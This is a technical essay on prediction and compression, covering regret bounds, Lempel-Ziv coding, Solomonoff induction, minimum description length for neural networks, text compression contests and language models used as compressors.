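The regret of Laplace's rule never exceeds log₂(n + 1), because a coin gives the same probability to all C(n, m) sequences with m heads, and so at most 1/C(n, m) to each. A thousand heads in a row reaches this limit, since the best coin needs 0 bits and the rule needs about 10. Starting with half an imaginary head and half an imaginary tail, instead of one of each, reduces the regret on that sequence to 5.8 bits. This change corresponds to using a mixture that gives more weight to heavily biased coins.

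*Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss* (Fogel and Feder, 2025) describes the predictor with the smallest possible worst-case regret. It gives each sequence a probability proportional to the one assigned by the coin that fits that sequence best. Its regret is the same on every sequence, about 5.3 bits for a thousand tosses. Mixtures are more practical because this predictor is generally hard to compute and requires the length of the data in advance.

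All these figures are close to ½ log₂ 1000 = 5.0. After n tosses the data determine the bias only to within about 1/√n, so a description of the data needs to give the bias only to that precision. That means picking one of about √n distinguishable values, which takes about ½ log₂ n bits. For the same reason, not knowing which source in a smooth family with k adjustable parameters produced the data adds about (k/2) log₂ n bits. Jorma Rissanen proved that no predictor can do noticeably better on more than a negligible fraction of the sources in such a family.

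The number of extra bits per symbol needed to learn the parameters shrinks quickly as long as k is small. A table of next-letter probabilities for each preceding letter, with 27 symbols, has 27 × 26 = 702 free parameters. By the formula, learning it from a million characters takes about 7,000 bits, or 0.007 bits per character. With two preceding letters, the table has 18,954 parameters and adds 0.19 bits per character. With three, the formula gives more than 5 bits per character, above the 4.75 bits of an uncompressed character. The formula no longer applies there, because most of the table's entries would never receive enough data, but the result still illustrates why nobody can learn English by filling in ever larger tables.

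Parameters that barely affect the data add less regret. Aggarwal (2026), in *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction*, analysed a source in which every past input influences the next event, with influence that fades over time. Learning an influence too weak to detect adds about as much regret as ignoring it. If the limits on the influences shrink exponentially with age, the total regret over T predictions grows only as the square of log T, although the source has infinitely many parameters. If they shrink as the inverse square of the age, it grows as the fourth root of T. Either way, the regret per prediction goes to zero as T grows.

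### Lempel-Ziv coding

A predictor can also do without a list of parameters. Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv's 1978 compression algorithm cuts the data into phrases, each of which is the shortest string that has not yet been a phrase. The string 00101010100 becomes

0 | 01 | 010 | 1 | 0100.

Each phrase is an earlier phrase, possibly empty, with one symbol added at the end. The compressor sends the added symbol and a pointer to the earlier phrase. With c phrases, a pointer takes about log₂ c bits, so the compressed file takes about c log₂ c bits. Repetitive data produce long phrases, and therefore few of them.

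*Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences* (Feder, Merhav and Gutman, 1992) explains how to read the same procedure as a predictor. The predictor groups bits by the part of the phrase that came before them and applies Laplace's rule separately to each group. In the example, the bits that begin a phrase are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, and the successive forecasts for a 0 there are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 4/6. Multiplying the probabilities given to the bits that occurred in each phrase gives the five phrases probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6. Their product, 1/720, is the probability of the whole string, which amounts to 9.5 bits of surprise for eleven bits of data.

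Feder and colleagues compared this predictor with finite-state predictors, which have a fixed number of internal states, move between them as they read the data, and base each guess only on the current state. They measured error by wrong guesses instead of log loss. They proved that on any binary sequence, the Lempel-Ziv predictor's long-run error rate is no higher than that of any finite-state predictor, even one chosen in hindsight as the best for that sequence.

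A predictor has to randomize its guesses when the counts of the two symbols are nearly even, not only when they are tied. On 010101…, a predictor that guesses the more frequent symbol so far, and tosses a coin when the counts are tied, is wrong 75% of the time. A predictor that always guesses 0 is wrong half the time.

The proof first compares finite-state machines with predictors that use only the last k bits. A machine with S states can store at most log₂ S bits about the past. Spread over k + 1 successive symbols, this gives it only a small advantage per symbol, and Feder and colleagues show that its error rate can be at most √(ln S / (2(k + 1))) lower than that of the best k-bit predictor. The Lempel-Ziv predictor's phrases keep getting longer, so it predicts most bits from contexts longer than any fixed k. Only the first k bits of each phrase have a shorter context, and their share of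 the data shrinks toward zero. The Lempel-Ziv predictor therefore eventually does as well as every predictor with a fixed context length, and hence as well as every finite-state machine.

The corresponding result for code length is that the number of bits Lempel-Ziv coding uses per symbol approaches the entropy rate of any stationary ergodic source. The entropy rate is the entropy per symbol given everything that came before. A stationary ergodic source is roughly one whose statistics do not change over time and show up in full in any single long run. A code that approaches the entropy rate for every source in a class is called universal for that class.

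### What a universal code learns

Such generality makes convergence slow. Feder and colleagues calculate that after n bits, the Lempel-Ziv predictor is roughly comparable to one that uses the last log₂(n/log₂ n) bits, which is about 16 bits after a million and 25 after a billion. The guaranteed gap in error rate shrinks only as 1/√(log n), whereas the gap in log loss for Laplace's rule on a coin shrinks as (log n)/n.

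No predictor can guarantee a fixed rate of convergence for every stationary ergodic source. Consider a source that repeats one block of two million random-looking bits forever. Its entropy rate is zero, but for any predictor there is some block for which encoding the first million bits takes an average of at least a million bits. Merhav and Feder call Lempel-Ziv coding weakly universal because it converges to the entropy rate of every source in the class, but nobody can say in advance how much data it will need.

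Convergence is also slow on real text. Kontoyiannis's estimate for Jane Austen's writing, which uses a method closely related to Lempel-Ziv coding, was 2.00 bits per character from 10,000 characters, 1.87 from 100,000, and 1.77 from a million. Cover and King's subjects reached about 1.3 on a different book, but they had spent years learning English, while the estimator started with no knowledge of the language.

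How these predictors work also bears on whether prediction requires a model of the source. On the biased coin, Laplace's rule keeps two counts, which together give the bias. After a million tosses, the Lempel-Ziv predictor has tens of thousands of files and estimates the same bias separately in each one. Both approach 0.469 bits per toss. A predictor can therefore reach the entropy rate even if it stores the source's only regularity as thousands of separate estimates and nothing in it represents the independence of the tosses.

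Finite-state regularities are also the only ones that Lempel-Ziv coding is sure to find. For example, a program of a few lines can print every binary string in order of length (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on), joined into one endless sequence. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm splits this sequence into those same strings, which is the largest number of phrases it could have, so the compressed file is longer than the original. No finite-state predictor does better than chance on the sequence in the long run. Detecting this kind of regularity requires a larger reference class, and the natural candidate is a mixture over all programs.

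## Solomonoff induction and minimum description length

In 1964, Solomonoff proposed a mixture over all programs. In that setting, premise 2 (that the shortest code for the data uses every regularity in them) becomes a theorem. No computer can reliably find this shortest code, so Jorma Rissanen and others developed the minimum description length principle, a practical version that compares only codes a computer can use.

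### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and stops. The programs must form a prefix code, so that the computer can tell where each one ends. Kraft's inequality then implies that the sum of 2^(−K(x)) over all strings is at most 1.

A short program can print a million zeros by storing the number one million and printing that many zeros. In *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Vitányi and Li (2008) show that the shortest program for n zeros has at most about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits plus a constant, which is about 29 bits plus the constant for a million zeros. Most strings have no short program, because Kraft's inequality limits the number of short programs just as it limits the number of short codewords.

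Premise 2 follows from a short argument. Let p be the shortest program for x, and suppose p contains a regularity that lets a shorter program q print it. A program that runs q and then runs what q printed will output x, and it is longer than q only by the c bits of the fixed instruction to run the result. Since p is the shortest program for x, q can be at most c bits shorter than p. So p looks random, and it already uses any regularity in x that could save more than c further bits.

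K(x) depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. You can turn a program in language A into one in language B by putting an interpreter for A in front of it. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on x, so switching from A to B raises K(x) by at most that length.

No program can compute K(x) for every x. If a program of c bits could, we could write a second program that goes through all strings in order, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds N. Such a string exists because there are only finitely many programs of N bits or fewer. The second program needs c bits, a few more for the search, and about 2 log₂ N to state N. For large enough N, this total is less than N, so a program shorter than N bits prints a string whose complexity exceeds N, which is a contradiction. A computer can still find upper limits on K(x) by running all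 programs in parallel and keeping the shortest one that has printed x so far, but this method can't rule out that a shorter program, still running, will print x later.

### Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff's predictor spreads its initial stake over all programs, and a program of ℓ bits receives the weight 2^(−ℓ). We can picture this as a computer that reads fair coin tosses as its program. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x, and the forecast that the next symbol after x is 1 is M(x1)/M(x). (Some programs print x and then run forever in silence, so the forecasts for 0 and 1 can add up to slightly less than one. The results below allow for this.)

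The mixture covers random sources as well as deterministic ones. A program can contain the source's probabilities and an arithmetic decoder, and treat the coin tosses that follow as a compressed file. The decoder outputs the string x with exactly the probability μ(x) that the source gives it. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) uses a machine of this kind in its proofs.

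Let K(source) be the length of the shortest program that imitates the source in this way. The coin tosses produce that program with probability 2^(−K(source)), so for every string x

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(source)) × μ(x).

The mixture's surprisal on x, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it assigns to x, exceeds the source's by at most K(source) bits. This bound on the regret does not grow with the length of x.

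The rest of the derivation turns bits into errors of probability:

1. Averaged over the source, the total regret is the sum of the KL divergences between the two forecasts at each step. This sum is at most K(source) bits, or K(source) × ln 2 in natural units.
2. For a binary symbol, the KL divergence in natural units is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities. (For forecasts of 0.9 and 0.8 the divergence is 0.037, and twice the squared difference is 0.02.)
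3. The expected squared differences, added up over an endless sequence, therefore come to at most K(source) × ln 2 / 2.

For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the limit is 347, so on average at most about 34,700 forecasts in the infinite sequence can be wrong by 0.1 or more. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a similar bound with an additive constant and concludes that the forecasts converge to the source's with probability one, whichever computable source produced the data.

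When the source is deterministic, the mixture's total surprise is at most K(source) bits. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit, so a source whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long can cause at most 1,000 wrong guesses. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* also puts the number of errors on the order of the source's complexity. Lempel-Ziv coding lengthens the sequence that lists every binary string in order, but a program of a few lines can generate it, so Solomonoff's predictor would soon stop making mistakes on it.

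In an example from Vitányi and Li, the even positions of a sequence hold the successive digits of π and the odd positions hold random digits. The predictor's forecasts converge to certainty at the even positions and to a probability of one tenth for each digit at the odd positions.

The bound limits total squared error, so it is useful only when the sequence has more symbols than the value of the bound. The squared error on each symbol is at most 1, so for a 1,000-bit source the bound allows completely wrong forecasts for the first 347 symbols. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes the theorem as the justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity. If the shortest program for a body of text and the people who wrote it took a trillion bits, the theorem would guarantee nothing about a predictor's forecasts over the first billion characters.

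### What the mixture has learned

The mixture's forecasts approach those of the source, but the mixture need not concentrate its weight on the source's program. The odds between two programs change only when they give the data different probabilities. One program might print the digits of π forever, and another might print them up to the 10^100th digit and zeros after that. If the second is 100 bits longer, its weight stays at 2^(−100) of the first's through the first 10^100 digits, which is more than anyone will ever observe.

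The source's own program can also have almost no weight while the forecasts are excellent. For example, suppose a coin's probability of heads is a number near 0.9 that takes 1,000 bits to write down. Over a million tosses, a short program that applies Laplace's rule loses only about 10 bits relative to the true probability. The exact program starts about 1,000 bits behind because of its length, so after a million tosses the odds against it are still around 2^990 to 1. The mixture forecasts the coin almost perfectly, mainly through programs that estimate the bias from the data. These programs would outweigh the exact one until about 2^2000 tosses.

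The best forecast may differ from the forecast of every individual hypothesis. Vitányi and Li consider a coin that lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, when the evidence so far gives the first possibility a probability of 2/3. The more probable hypothesis forecasts heads with probability 1/3, but the best forecast is the average of the two forecasts weighted by the probability of each hypothesis, 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

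A predictor could use only the single program with the best combination of length and fit, but this reduces accuracy. For a source with initial weight w, Poland and Zeugmann, in *Fundamental Research for Knowledge Federation*, give a bound on total squared error of order log(1/w) for the mixture and 1/w for the best single model. They report that no better bound for the single model holds in general, even when the class contains only models of coin flips. If w is 2^(−1000), the mixture's bound is in the hundreds, while the single model's has about 300 digits, though these are worst cases. Vitányi and Li prove that on data typical of a computable source, the most probable continuation of a long string is also, up to a constant number of bits, the one that adds least to the length of the shortest program. On untypical data, prediction from the shortest program can fail where the mixture succeeds.

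Premise 2 therefore holds for the shortest program, but the best predictor is a weighted mixture of programs. The mixture uses the source's regularities in the sense that its code is short. Besides the source's program, it contains many others whose output has matched that program's so far.

### The choice of language

The weights depend on the programming language, which matters for short data. For example, we can build a contrived computer that reads 1,000 bits and, unless they are all 1, prints zeros forever. If they are all 1, it runs the rest of its input as an ordinary computer would. The mixture for this computer gives almost all its probability to the sequence of all zeros. Its loss is about 1,000 bits when the first 1 arrives, and after that its forecasts match those of the ordinary mixture.

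The constant therefore enters the bound only once, as 1,000 added to K(source). Theorists studying the limit of endless data can ignore it. For a finite file, "simple" means simple in a particular language, and the theory does not specify which one. A program of moderate size in one ordinary programming language can interpret another, so the difference in description length between them is small compared with a gigabyte of text but large compared with a paragraph.

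### Limiting the computation

Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable too. One way to see this is to suppose that a program could compute its forecasts. A second program could then generate a sequence by always choosing the symbol that the predictor thinks less likely. Each symbol would add at least one bit of surprise, so the total would grow without limit. But the sequence comes from a program of fixed length, and the theorem limits the total surprise to that length. Filan and colleagues apply the same argument to more limited predictors. A predictor that succeeds on every sequence a class of computations can generate must lie outside that class.

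Leonid Levin proposed a computable substitute that penalizes programs for running time as well as length. The Kt complexity of a string is the minimum, over all programs that output it, of the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time, so one more bit of length counts the same as a doubling of the time. The matching search procedure works in phases. Phase i runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, where |p| is the length of p. A 30-bit program that needs 2^10 steps finishes in phase 40. By Filan and colleagues' count, the search will have taken about 9 × 10^13 steps by the end of that phase. No computer could run the search long enough to find a hundred-bit program, so the method is computable but impractical.

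In 2002, Jürgen Schmidhuber based a predictor, the speed prior, on this search. Up to a constant factor, it weights a program of length ℓ that runs for t steps by 2^(−2ℓ)/t. Filan and colleagues proposed a variant with the weight 2^(−ℓ)/t. Under this variant, the strings that no program can produce within t steps have a combined probability of at most 1/t.

Dividing by t adds log₂ t bits of regret. For a program that needs n² steps to print n symbols, that is about 40 bits for a million symbols. Filan and colleagues prove that for any source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, the variant's total KL divergence from the source grows at most logarithmically in n, while Solomonoff's stays below a constant. On deterministic sequences of this kind, the number of wrong guesses is at most of order log n for both priors.

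Schmidhuber's version has a weaker guarantee on random sources because its weight counts each program's length twice. A program that prints a particular run of coin tosses has to contain the tosses, so they are counted twice as well. The resulting bound on the regret grows in proportion to the data, so it doesn't guarantee good predictions. Filan and colleagues suspect that Schmidhuber's prior does not predict random sources in general, but they leave the question open.

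Filan and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time program can approximate either prior on all strings. The best methods they found take time exponential in the length of the data for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the variant. If a polynomial-time program generates the sequence, forecasting along it with Schmidhuber's prior also takes only polynomial time. But that time includes a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the program, so forecasting is still infeasible when the program is a thousand bits long.

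### Three codes for a thousand tosses

Because the ideal is uncomputable, Rissanen fixed a class of models in advance and looked for the shortest code that uses the class. According to Vitányi and Li, Solomonoff's work inspired him, while Chris Wallace and colleagues arrived at a related principle independently. Peter Grünwald's 2007 textbook sets out the modern theory.

In this theory a model usually means a family of distributions, such as all coins. A family does not determine a code on its own, because Kraft's inequality converts one distribution at a time. Each of three standard codes gets around this differently:

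- A two-part code states one member of the family and then encodes the data with it.
- A mixture code encodes the data with a weighted average of all the members.
- A prequential code predicts each item, or block of items, with a model fitted to the items before it.

We can compare them on the biased coin, with 900 heads in 1,000 tosses. For the two-part codes, suppose the sender and receiver have divided the range from 0 to 1 into equal segments and use each segment's midpoint as a possible bias. The last row assumes that heads make up nine tenths of each block.

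| Code | Bits for the bias | Bits for the tosses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best coin, already known to the receiver | 0 | 469.0 | 469.0 |
| Two-part, 8 possible biases | 3 | 483.8 | 486.8 |
| Two-part, 16 possible biases | 4 | 469.3 | 473.3 |
| Two-part, 32 possible biases | 5 | 469.7 | 474.7 |
| Two-part, 1,024 possible biases | 10 | 469.0 | 479.0 |
| Mixture of all biases, equally weighted | none sent | 474.4 | 474.4 |
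| Prequential, Laplace's rule after every toss | none sent | 474.4 | 474.4 |
| Prequential, refitted after 10 and 100 tosses | none sent | 477.1 | 477.1 |

With eight values, the sender has to use 0.9375 for a coin near 0.9, and the poor fit adds 15 bits. With 1,024 values, the fit is perfect, but the sender uses bits on digits that the data barely determine. About 24 neighbouring values would have fit almost equally well, so specifying one of them wastes log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits. A mixture of the same 1,024 coins avoids this loss because it adds up their probabilities instead of picking one, and its total is again 474.4 bits. With the same weights, a mixture code is never longer than the two-part code.

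The 16-value code beats the mixture in this table because one of its values, 0.906, happens to be close to 0.9. If the coin had landed heads 875 times, a frequency halfway between two of the code's values, the code would have needed about 10 bits more than the best coin, and the mixture about 5 bits more.

Laplace's rule gives the mixture's forecast for the next toss, so the first prequential row matches the mixture exactly. The last row is for a learner too slow to refit after every toss. It uses one bit for each of the first ten tosses, because it has no data yet. It then applies Laplace's rule to those ten to predict the next 90, and to the first hundred to predict the last 900. The three blocks take 5.3, 2.4 and 0.4 more bits than they would with the best coin. These extra bits take the place of an explicit statement of the bias, and nearly all of them come in the first hundred tosses.

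### Why the model's bits count

Compressing a file well proves little about a code that was designed after seeing the file. The same problem arises in a milder form whenever someone fits a flexible model and reports only how well it fits. Vitányi and Li illustrate this with curve fitting. A polynomial of degree n − 1 passes through any n points exactly, but its n coefficients take as many bits as the n values they reproduce. If all but one of the points lie on a parabola, three coefficients and a correction for the stray point take fewer bits than the n coefficients once there are more than a handful of points.

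The description length must also include all the bits needed to encode the data given the model. Vitányi and Li describe a version of the principle that counts only the model and its exceptions. If someone used it to learn English grammar from the *Oxford English Dictionary*, it would select a grammar that allows every sequence of letters, because that grammar is tiny and has no exceptions. Counting the bits needed to encode the text would rule this grammar out, because it does nothing to shorten the text.

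Neural networks seem to do badly by this measure because they have so many parameters, the adjustable numbers also called weights. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) tests this on image labels. Two people have the same set of images, and one sends the correct labels to the other. For MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, sending the labels without a model takes log₂ 10 bits each, or 199,000 in total. Sending a network's weights at 32 bits each takes more than 8.6 million bits, over 40 times as much, before any labels are sent. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, the labels take 166,000 bits without a model, and the weights take more than 428 million. Even after compression with methods used to fit networks on phones, the MNIST weights took more than 400,000 bits.

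Storing the weights one by one is wasteful because the data do not determine them nearly that precisely. The earlier rule for a smooth family gives each parameter about ½ log₂ n bits for n data points, or about 8 bits for MNIST. That would still be far too many bits for a million weights, but the rule assumes that each parameter has its own effect on the forecasts. In a network, many settings of the weights give the same forecasts. For example, reordering the 200 units of a hidden layer along with their connections leaves the output unchanged, yet a code for the weights uses about 1,245 bits to record the order.

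One remedy is to send the weights imprecisely. In a variational code, the sender draws the weights at random from a distribution fitted to the data. Once the receiver knows the weights and the labels, it can work out which random choices the sender made. Those choices can carry a separate message, so their bits are subtracted from the code length. The resulting length is the KL divergence of the fitted distribution from one agreed in advance, plus the average number of bits needed to encode the labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) classes this as a two-part code because it still transmits the model explicitly. Blier and Ollivier's best variational codes took about 22,000 bits for MNIST and 89,000 for CIFAR-10. They used small networks that classified new images less accurately than ordinary networks. Training directly minimises this code length, and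 Blier and Ollivier could not explain why it was still so high.

### Coding without sending the network

The prequential code removed this difficulty because the receiver trains the network itself, so its weights are never sent. The sender transmits the first few labels without a model. Both parties then train the same network on those labels, with the same starting weights and random seed, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on all the labels so far, and repeat until every label has been sent. For MNIST this took 4,100 bits, and the final network classified 99.5% of new images correctly. For CIFAR-10 it took 45,300 bits, and the final network classified 93% correctly.

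This showed that a network with a very large number of weights can give a short code for its data, even when the code includes the weights. Under strong assumptions, including that each parameter has its own effect and that the data come from the model family, the three codes in the previous table have nearly the same length for large n. Deep networks violate those assumptions, and on MNIST the code lengths differed by up to a factor of five.

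The 4,100 bits exclude the images, the network's design and the training program, which the two parties shared beforehand. The saving of 195,000 bits is about 24 kilobytes, so the conclusion still holds if the training program can be written in less than that. Blier and Ollivier also chose the settings that compressed best, but this matters little because identifying one choice among a thousand takes ten bits.

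Large networks do badly at the start, when they have few examples to learn from. After 1,000 images, one network on CIFAR-10 was encoding new labels in fewer bits than the no-model code, but it needed 5,000 images before its total code length was shorter. Blier and Ollivier reduced the number of extra bits used early on by letting the code switch between models as the data accumulated.

Earlier work had shown that image networks can learn to reproduce completely random training labels. Random labels almost never have a short code, so such a network's weights must hold practically all the information in the labels. When Blier and Ollivier trained a variational network on random labels, the code length settled at the length needed to encode the labels without a model, and the weights held no information about the labels. A code length that includes the model can therefore distinguish memorising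 from learning, unlike accuracy on the training data.

Blier and Ollivier measured what the weights had learned from the data by subtracting the final network's loss on the labels from the prequential code length for the same labels. This left a gap in the argument, because a prequential code encodes only the labels, not the weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that if training is deterministic, the average difference is at least the average number of bits needed to identify the trained weights, using a code matched to how often training produces each setting of them. No code is shorter on average, so the theorem does not mean that anyone could write the weights down in so few bits.

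The theorem requires that the probability the trained network gives the training labels be at least as high as the probability of those labels given only that training ended at these particular weights. This condition fails for a network that fits its training data badly, and for one that memorises so thoroughly that the weights almost reveal the labels. Nobody can check it directly for a realistic network.

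Yang and colleagues therefore tested whether the difference tracks how much worse a network does on new images than on its training images. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.92, compared with 0.25 for an earlier estimate of the information in the weights. Part of this agreement is built in, because the later blocks of a prequential code are new images for a nearly trained network, so both quantities compare the loss on unseen data with the loss on training data. The difference was negative for three badly underfitted networks on CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred categories, and a length cannot be negative. The experiments covered only image classifiers, and Yang and colleagues leave language models, whose training data are usually too large to fit closely, for later work.

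## What compression benchmarks measure

Blier and Ollivier separated learning from memorising by counting the bits needed to encode the model as well as the data, but only for image labels. Two public contests, the Large Text Compression Benchmark and the Hutter Prize, apply the same accounting to text. Entrants aim for the shortest lossless encoding of one billion bytes of English Wikipedia, and the size of the program that restores the file counts toward the total.

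### The case for a text test

The contests put into practice Mahoney's 1999 proposal to use text compression as a test for artificial intelligence. His argument about Turing's imitation game concerned an ideal compressor. He later explained why a compressor that is good but not ideal must also use some knowledge of language. A speech recogniser has to choose between "recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach", which sound almost the same, so it needs to estimate which phrase people are more likely to say. A compressor needs the same estimate to give the more likely phrase the shorter code.

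People make such judgements easily, yet nobody can compress a book in their head, which seems to count against the test. Mahoney replies that the obstacle is the coding, which requires the sender and receiver to have identical probabilities. Two copies of a deterministic program meet this requirement, but two people never do, and even one person's probabilities change from day to day.

He chose Wikipedia because many people have corrected it and it covers a lot of knowledge. A gigabyte is roughly how much language a person takes in over a lifetime, at several hours a day. He avoided a much larger collection because a program could use it to estimate the probability of a sentence by counting how often it occurs, whereas people can judge sentences they have never seen.

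### The rules

Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by the compressed size of enwik9, a file of Wikipedia text, plus the size of a zip archive containing the decompressor. Time and memory do not affect the ranking, and there is no prize money. If the decompressor's size didn't count, an entrant could put a copy of enwik9 inside it and submit an empty compressed file. Any dictionary or trained network that the decompressor needs counts toward the total for the same reason.

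Each entry is therefore a complete program that prints enwik9, and its size is an upper bound on the file's Kolmogorov complexity in the languages the rules allow. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate how much smaller an entry could be.

The Hutter Prize began in 2006 with the first 100 million bytes of the same file and moved to the full billion in 2020. Its entries must run in under 50 hours with less than 10 gigabytes of memory. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, adds that they may not use graphics processors or a network connection. The rules of the Hutter Prize set each award at

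500,000 euros × (L − S)/L,

where L is the previous record and S the new one. An entry has to improve the record by at least 1% to win anything. In 2024 Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll reduced it by 1.59%, from 112.6 to 110.8 million bytes, and received 7,950 euros.

The same rules let a program reject every input except enwik9, and entrants tune their programs to that file. The page for Orav and Knoll's *fx2-cmix* lists a new article order and a Wikipedia-specific transformation among its main changes. Putting related articles next to each other helps a program that predicts each article partly from the text just before it. This counts as a regularity in the sense of premise 2, but it is specific to one encyclopedia. *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* evaluates general-purpose compressors instead.

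### The records in late 2026

The table gives totals for enwik9 with the decompressor included. The times come from different machines.

| Program | Total, millions of bytes | Bits per byte | Method | Time to restore the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 322.6 | 2.58 | Repeated strings | 17 seconds |
| xz | 197.4 | 1.58 | Repeated strings | 20 seconds |
| fx2-cmix | 110.4 | 0.88 | Context mixing | About 50 hours |
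| cmix v21 | 108.2 | 0.87 | Context mixing | 7.4 days |
| NNCP v3.2 | 107.3 | 0.86 | Transformer | 2.8 days |
| tufazip v2 | 105.4 | 0.84 | Transformer | 7.5 days |
| cmix-neif 2.0 | 89.4 | 0.71 | Transformer and hand-built models | 49 hours |

In context mixing, many small hand-built models each forecast the next bit, for example from the last few letters or the current word. A mixer combines their forecasts and adjusts its weights as it goes. NNCP and tufazip instead train a Transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, while compressing the file. They use a prequential code like Blier and Ollivier's.

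NNCP led the benchmark in March 2026. The first version of tufazip was second when its author submitted it in early September. According to Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*, an improved version of tufazip was 13th on 19 November, and all twelve entries above it combined a Transformer with hand-built models. The smallest total in the article is cmix-neif's 89.35 million bytes, which took four processor cores about two days. The hybrids' lead suggests that hand-built models still find regularities that a Transformer does not learn from a single gigabyte.

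On the Hutter Prize's list, the record in April 2026 was still fx2-cmix, at 110,793,128 bytes. The benchmark lists the same program at 110,351,665 bytes. The prize also counts the compressor, which probably explains the difference.

### Language models as compressors

Delétang and colleagues started the modern work on this subject in 2023 by using language models that were already trained. The largest was DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. They split enwik9, a gigabyte of text, into pieces of 2,048 bytes, had the model predict each piece one token at a time, and used arithmetic coding to convert the predictions into a code. Chinchilla compressed enwik9 to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for gzip.

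They also tested Chinchilla on two kinds of data it had not been trained on: a gigabyte of small greyscale patches from photographs, with one byte per pixel, and a gigabyte of speech from audiobooks. According to the paper's abstract, the model compressed the patches to 43.4% of their raw size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG, and the speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. The results table in the same version of the paper gives 48.0% and 21.0% for Chinchilla, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the model beats PNG and FLAC on either pair. It also beats LZMA2, the general-purpose compressor in 7-Zip, which did slightly better than PNG and FLAC (57.9% and 29.9%) when it could process the whole gigabyte at once.

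A text model can compress images because it adapts to the earlier part of each piece, without any change to its parameters. It compressed better as it read further. Small Transformers trained only on Wikipedia adapted badly. One with 3.2 million parameters compressed enwik9 to 17.0% of its original size but more than doubled the size of the images, to 215.8%. It gave high probabilities to text-like continuations, and log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. On random bytes, which no code can shorten, the small model's output was 224% of the original size and Chinchilla's was 100.8%. The large model has learned, among other things, to avoid confident predictions when it cannot tell what comes next.

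These percentages leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so the model and the compressed text together come to 14,008% of enwik9's original size. Chinchilla saves 0.24 bytes per byte of text compared with gzip, so at the same rates it would have to compress about 580 gigabytes of text before the savings equaled its own size. Compared with a compressor as good as NNCP, it would need almost six terabytes.

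Delétang and colleagues found that every dataset has a best model size, much as the two-part code for the biased coin was shortest with 16 possible values. The best size grows with the dataset.

Researchers have since tried to reduce how much the model adds to the compressed size. Tsai (2026) reports compressing enwik9 to about 18% of its original size, including the model, without any further training, and calls this the state of the art. That is slightly better than xz, at 19.7%, and far behind the leaders of Mahoney's ranking. Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues criticise recent papers for leaving out running times and ask when such methods would be worth using.

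In *tufazip* (He, 2026), the network's weights count toward the size of the archive. The network has 163 million parameters, which would take up 326 million bytes at two bytes each, three times the size of the finished archive. The archive instead stores a smaller starting model, with 34 million parameters at about one bit each, in 4.33 million bytes. The decompressor copies this model's two trained layers into twelve, and all twelve keep learning as it decompresses the file.

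An earlier version that learned everything from the file came to 105.98 million bytes, so the starting model saved about 4.9 million bytes of compressed text but added 4.33 million bytes of weights. A larger, six-layer starting model cut the compressed text to 99.17 million bytes, but its weights made the total larger than with no starting model. The contest is close enough that even the 23,002 bytes of pretrained weights in *cmix-obias*, a Hutter Prize submission, need justifying.

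### Bits per character and test scores

The contests show how well programs compress one file, but not whether better compression goes with broader ability. To study that question, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 public language models on compression and on twelve standard tests of knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics. For compression, they collected about 100 million characters in each area, from web pages, Python code and mathematics papers. They used recent material, which the models were unlikely to have trained on.

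The study measured compression in bits per character because models split text into tokens differently, so bits per token can't be compared across models. Every model had the same context limit of 1,900 tokens. Average test scores fell almost linearly as bits per character rose, with a correlation of −0.93. The root mean square error of the linear fit was 3.1 percentage points, about as much as rewording a test's instructions can change a model's score. Earlier and concurrent studies found similar relations within single families of models, while this one covered models from many developers with several architectures.

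Huang and colleagues call the relation a universal principle, a stronger claim than their evidence supports. The code and mathematics models were tested only in their own area, so at most 19 models contribute to the overall figure. All the models were competent. A model that cannot do a task at all might improve its compression for a long time before its score rose, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the linear relation may not hold for such models. The comparison also does not show whether compression produces ability, since a larger model with more training data would probably do better at both compression and the tests.

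Bits per character also leaves out the model's size. The smallest of the 31 models has 1.3 billion parameters, or 2.6 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the test corpora are around 0.1 gigabytes. Under the rules of the Hutter Prize, which count the model's size, all of these models would make the data larger. The contests reward a program for extracting structure from the file itself, whereas bits per character also rewards a model for what it learned in training.

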